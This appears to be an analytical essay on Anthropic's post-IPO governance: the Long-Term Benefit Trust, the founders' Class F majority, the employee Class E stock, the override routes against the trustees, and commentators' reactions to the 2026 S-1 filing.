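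According to Zinner, one of the Trust's four board seats carries an additional approval requirement. Whoever holds that approval power could leave the Trust without a majority, with three directors to the others' three, as it was after Jay Kreps resigned.

The co-founders' majority was a late addition. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking stockholders to approve it. In 2023, the lawyers had presented the override as a safeguard for stockholders. Under the new structure, most stockholders gave up any chance of outvoting the founders in a general vote.

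### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trustees

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the power to override it still exists after the listing, but the investors Stein-Perlman worried about in 2024 no longer hold it.

Descriptions of Class E stock support this reading. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to give employees a special class of stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections". The Trust's powers would be an obvious thing to protect, though neither description mentions them.

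An example shows why the employees would need a vote of their own. The seven co-founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together that is roughly a tenth of the company, and a larger part of Class A. Suppose there are 1,000 general votes:

- the co-founders' company has 501 through Class F
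- the co-founders have 75 through their own Class A shares
- employees have 100 through Class A
- outside investors have 324 through Class A

If an override required a supermajority of these votes in a single count, the founders and employees would have 676, short of even 75%, the lower of the two pooled thresholds in the older certificate. The founders and outside investors would have 900 and could override the trustees without the employees. Mowshowitz's reading would therefore be wrong under a single count, at least on these invented but plausible numbers.

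The override works if it needs separate consent from the co-founders' company, through Class F, and the employees, through Class E. Four of the company's seven members would then have to agree, and the founders would have to persuade enough employees. The trustees' objection would not stop them, and the outside investors' 324 votes would not count. This design is more likely, given what Class E seems to be for. How hard the override would be to use depends on the share of Class E votes required, which neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the S-1's cover gives.

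Outside investors cannot pass an override alone under either design. All the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, short of a majority. Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, have no general vote because they hold Class N shares. Outside investors may be able to block an override. They could do so in a single count with a high threshold, but not in separate votes of Class F and Class E.

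Fried and Reiter had asked whether the co-founders could protect the Trust from the other investors. For now they can, if an override needs either a general majority or the founders' separate consent. The founders probably could not abolish the Trust's powers just by using their 50.1% to amend the certificate, because Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on amendments that would harm its special rights. An override therefore has to use some other route, as loops argued before the filing.

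The new arrangement has a different weakness. Two of the seven founders are Anthropic's chief executive and president, and the Trust exists partly to choose directors who will supervise them. If Mowshowitz is right, the executives and their colleagues can remove that supervision with the staff's help. The arrangement helps protect the Trust from investors who dislike a costly safety decision, since they would have to win over the founders first, but it leaves trustees much more vulnerable if they lose confidence in the founders.

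Employees might restrain the founders, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission and could refuse to help dismantle the Trust. But they also work for the founders, and Rijo reports that anyone who joins a competitor loses their Class E stock. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, nearly all the staff sided with him. Employees who own shares would also have a financial reason to oppose trustees whose decisions lowered the share price.

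### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders' control is limited when no majority of the continuing founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes then generally follow the split among Class A stockholders. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 80% of the Class A votes are in favour, 80% of the Class F votes also go in favour, so the public stockholders decide the matter. A split among the founders would give outside investors much more influence, perhaps including over an override, if the rule applies to one.

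The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Until then, the founders' majority does not shrink as they leave, so if three were left, two could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg writes that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over Class F. Donating shares also does not always transfer the right to vote them. Two of the filed contracts are irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

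Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published the day after the filing, notes that companies once used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but that large American companies have mostly moved to annual elections. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A stock would need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors outside the Trust's control, and would still face the Trust's majority.

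Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. The Trust would certainly lose its main rival. But Class A shareholders would then hold the entire general vote, and the founders would have little Class A stock left if they had kept their pledges. If an override still depended on the general vote, outside investors could gain the power over the Trust that they now lack because of Class F. The trustees' long-term security therefore depends on what replaces the founders' consent in the override.

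Class T has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the stock ends or passes to someone not bound by the company's mission. Its stated reason is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but this is a modest safeguard because those provisions leave them so much discretion. If Class T ended while Class F still existed, and no other rule filled the Trust's seats, the general vote would elect the whole board, and the founders, who have more to gain from an override than anyone else, would control it.

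### The trustees' appointment, duties and information

The prospectus confirms Anthropic's 2023 account of how trustees are chosen. It adds that an appointment requires a majority of the existing trustees, which is three votes while one place is vacant, and that trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit.

The trustees must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice of proposed trustees. Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, using an exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules that it has because the Trust elects most of its board. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, and the lawyers had already disclosed in 2023 that trustees consulted the chief executive, but the arrangement is odd for a body meant to be independent of management.

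The accounts of the filing give less detail on how a trustee can be removed mid-term. The other trustees can decline to renew an unpopular trustee's term, so the most direct pressure on each trustee comes from them.

The Trust's power over directors is clearer. Fried and Reiter could not previously rule out a restriction on removing them. Anthropic's description on the S-1's cover includes the word "generally", which allows for exceptions, but the description would not fit a Trust that could never remove its own directors. The prospectus also gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, Popular AI reports.

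The prospectus cover gives the Trust's purpose as helping to ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". This is close to the company's 2023 wording and omits the lawyers' phrase about the pursuit of profit. Trustees with a duty to help achieve this balance could not properly ignore stockholders' financial interests, but that duty is much looser than a duty to make money, so they could more easily defend favouring an expensive delay. A court would, however, apply the operative clause rather than the summary on the cover.

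If the clause that Morley and colleagues disclosed still lets large, long-standing stockholders sue to enforce the agreement, and the threshold counts all equity, Amazon and Google might be able to sue the trustees even though they cannot vote against them. Both hold far more of the company than most stockholders could assemble as a group. If the explanation that Stein-Perlman received is right, the ability to sue would matter little as long as the trustees followed the agreement's rules.

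KSL does not report whether the trustees keep their earlier rights to information and to notice of major actions. It does report that the board has a new safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If loops was right that the Trust elected Liddell, both members are Trust appointees. They should be able to learn a great deal about Anthropic's models, but directors owe their duties to the company and may not be free to share everything with the trustees.

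### Reactions to the filing

Much of the first commentary was about the founders. Lichtenberg compared their share with the arrangements at Meta and other companies, and noted that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control is therefore common, but Anthropic is unusual in that the founders' majority cannot elect most of the board.

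KSL described the structure as insulating Anthropic from investor pressure so it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. Anthropic justified the structure in the filing by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Popular AI accepted that this might protect long-term research but objected that it gives a small group a great deal of authority over AI safety and acceptable uses. Mowshowitz was more sceptical about how the insulation would be used, and thought that in the S-1 Anthropic downplayed both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

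In the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) discussed the S-1 with the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita. Frazier introduced Anthropic's governance as an experiment, the word the company had used three years earlier.

The prospectus warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Anthropic nevertheless expected to raise about $117 billion, after fees and expenses, from the offering and the accompanying private sale, and the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83. This weakens the argument that a company like Anthropic must give investors an override to raise money. It is weaker evidence about 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. Buyers may also have trusted the founders to restrain the Trust for them.

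Some investors also have influence that does not depend on votes. All seven buyers in the private sale, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, received nonvoting Class N stock. Several supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that set conditions on financing and specify what happens if the company misses a rent payment. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner finds no evidence in the contracts that any supplier has used its rights to apply pressure, but a director considering a costly delay would have to take those bills into account, no matter who had elected that director.

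### What Anthropic has still not published

The Voting Agreement, which loops had asked Anthropic to publish, seems to be the most important contract still missing. Rijo's inventory includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but no Voting Agreement. The Voting Agreement may no longer matter, since private companies' voting agreements usually end when the companies go public, and the stockholders' agreement may have taken over some of its terms. Anthropic could clarify whether the Voting Agreement is still in force and what it required of the Trust.

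The inventory also names one trust agreement and no earlier versions. Outsiders can get past certificates from Delaware, but not past versions of the trust agreement. From the filing alone, they cannot tell how large a majority the override required in 2023, whether that figure rose as Anthropic had promised, what the company changed before it listed, or how secure the trustees were when they took so long to fill their seats.

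The trustees' deliberations remain private as well. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a two-page commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company has made significant progress, but adds, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Publishing minutes or a list of votes would let outsiders check how the trustees had used their powers, but it could also make candid discussion harder and expose confidential information about models. The trustees could instead publish a short annual statement of which directors they had considered removing and whether anyone had threatened an override. This would reveal much less and still answer the question critics have been asking since 2024.
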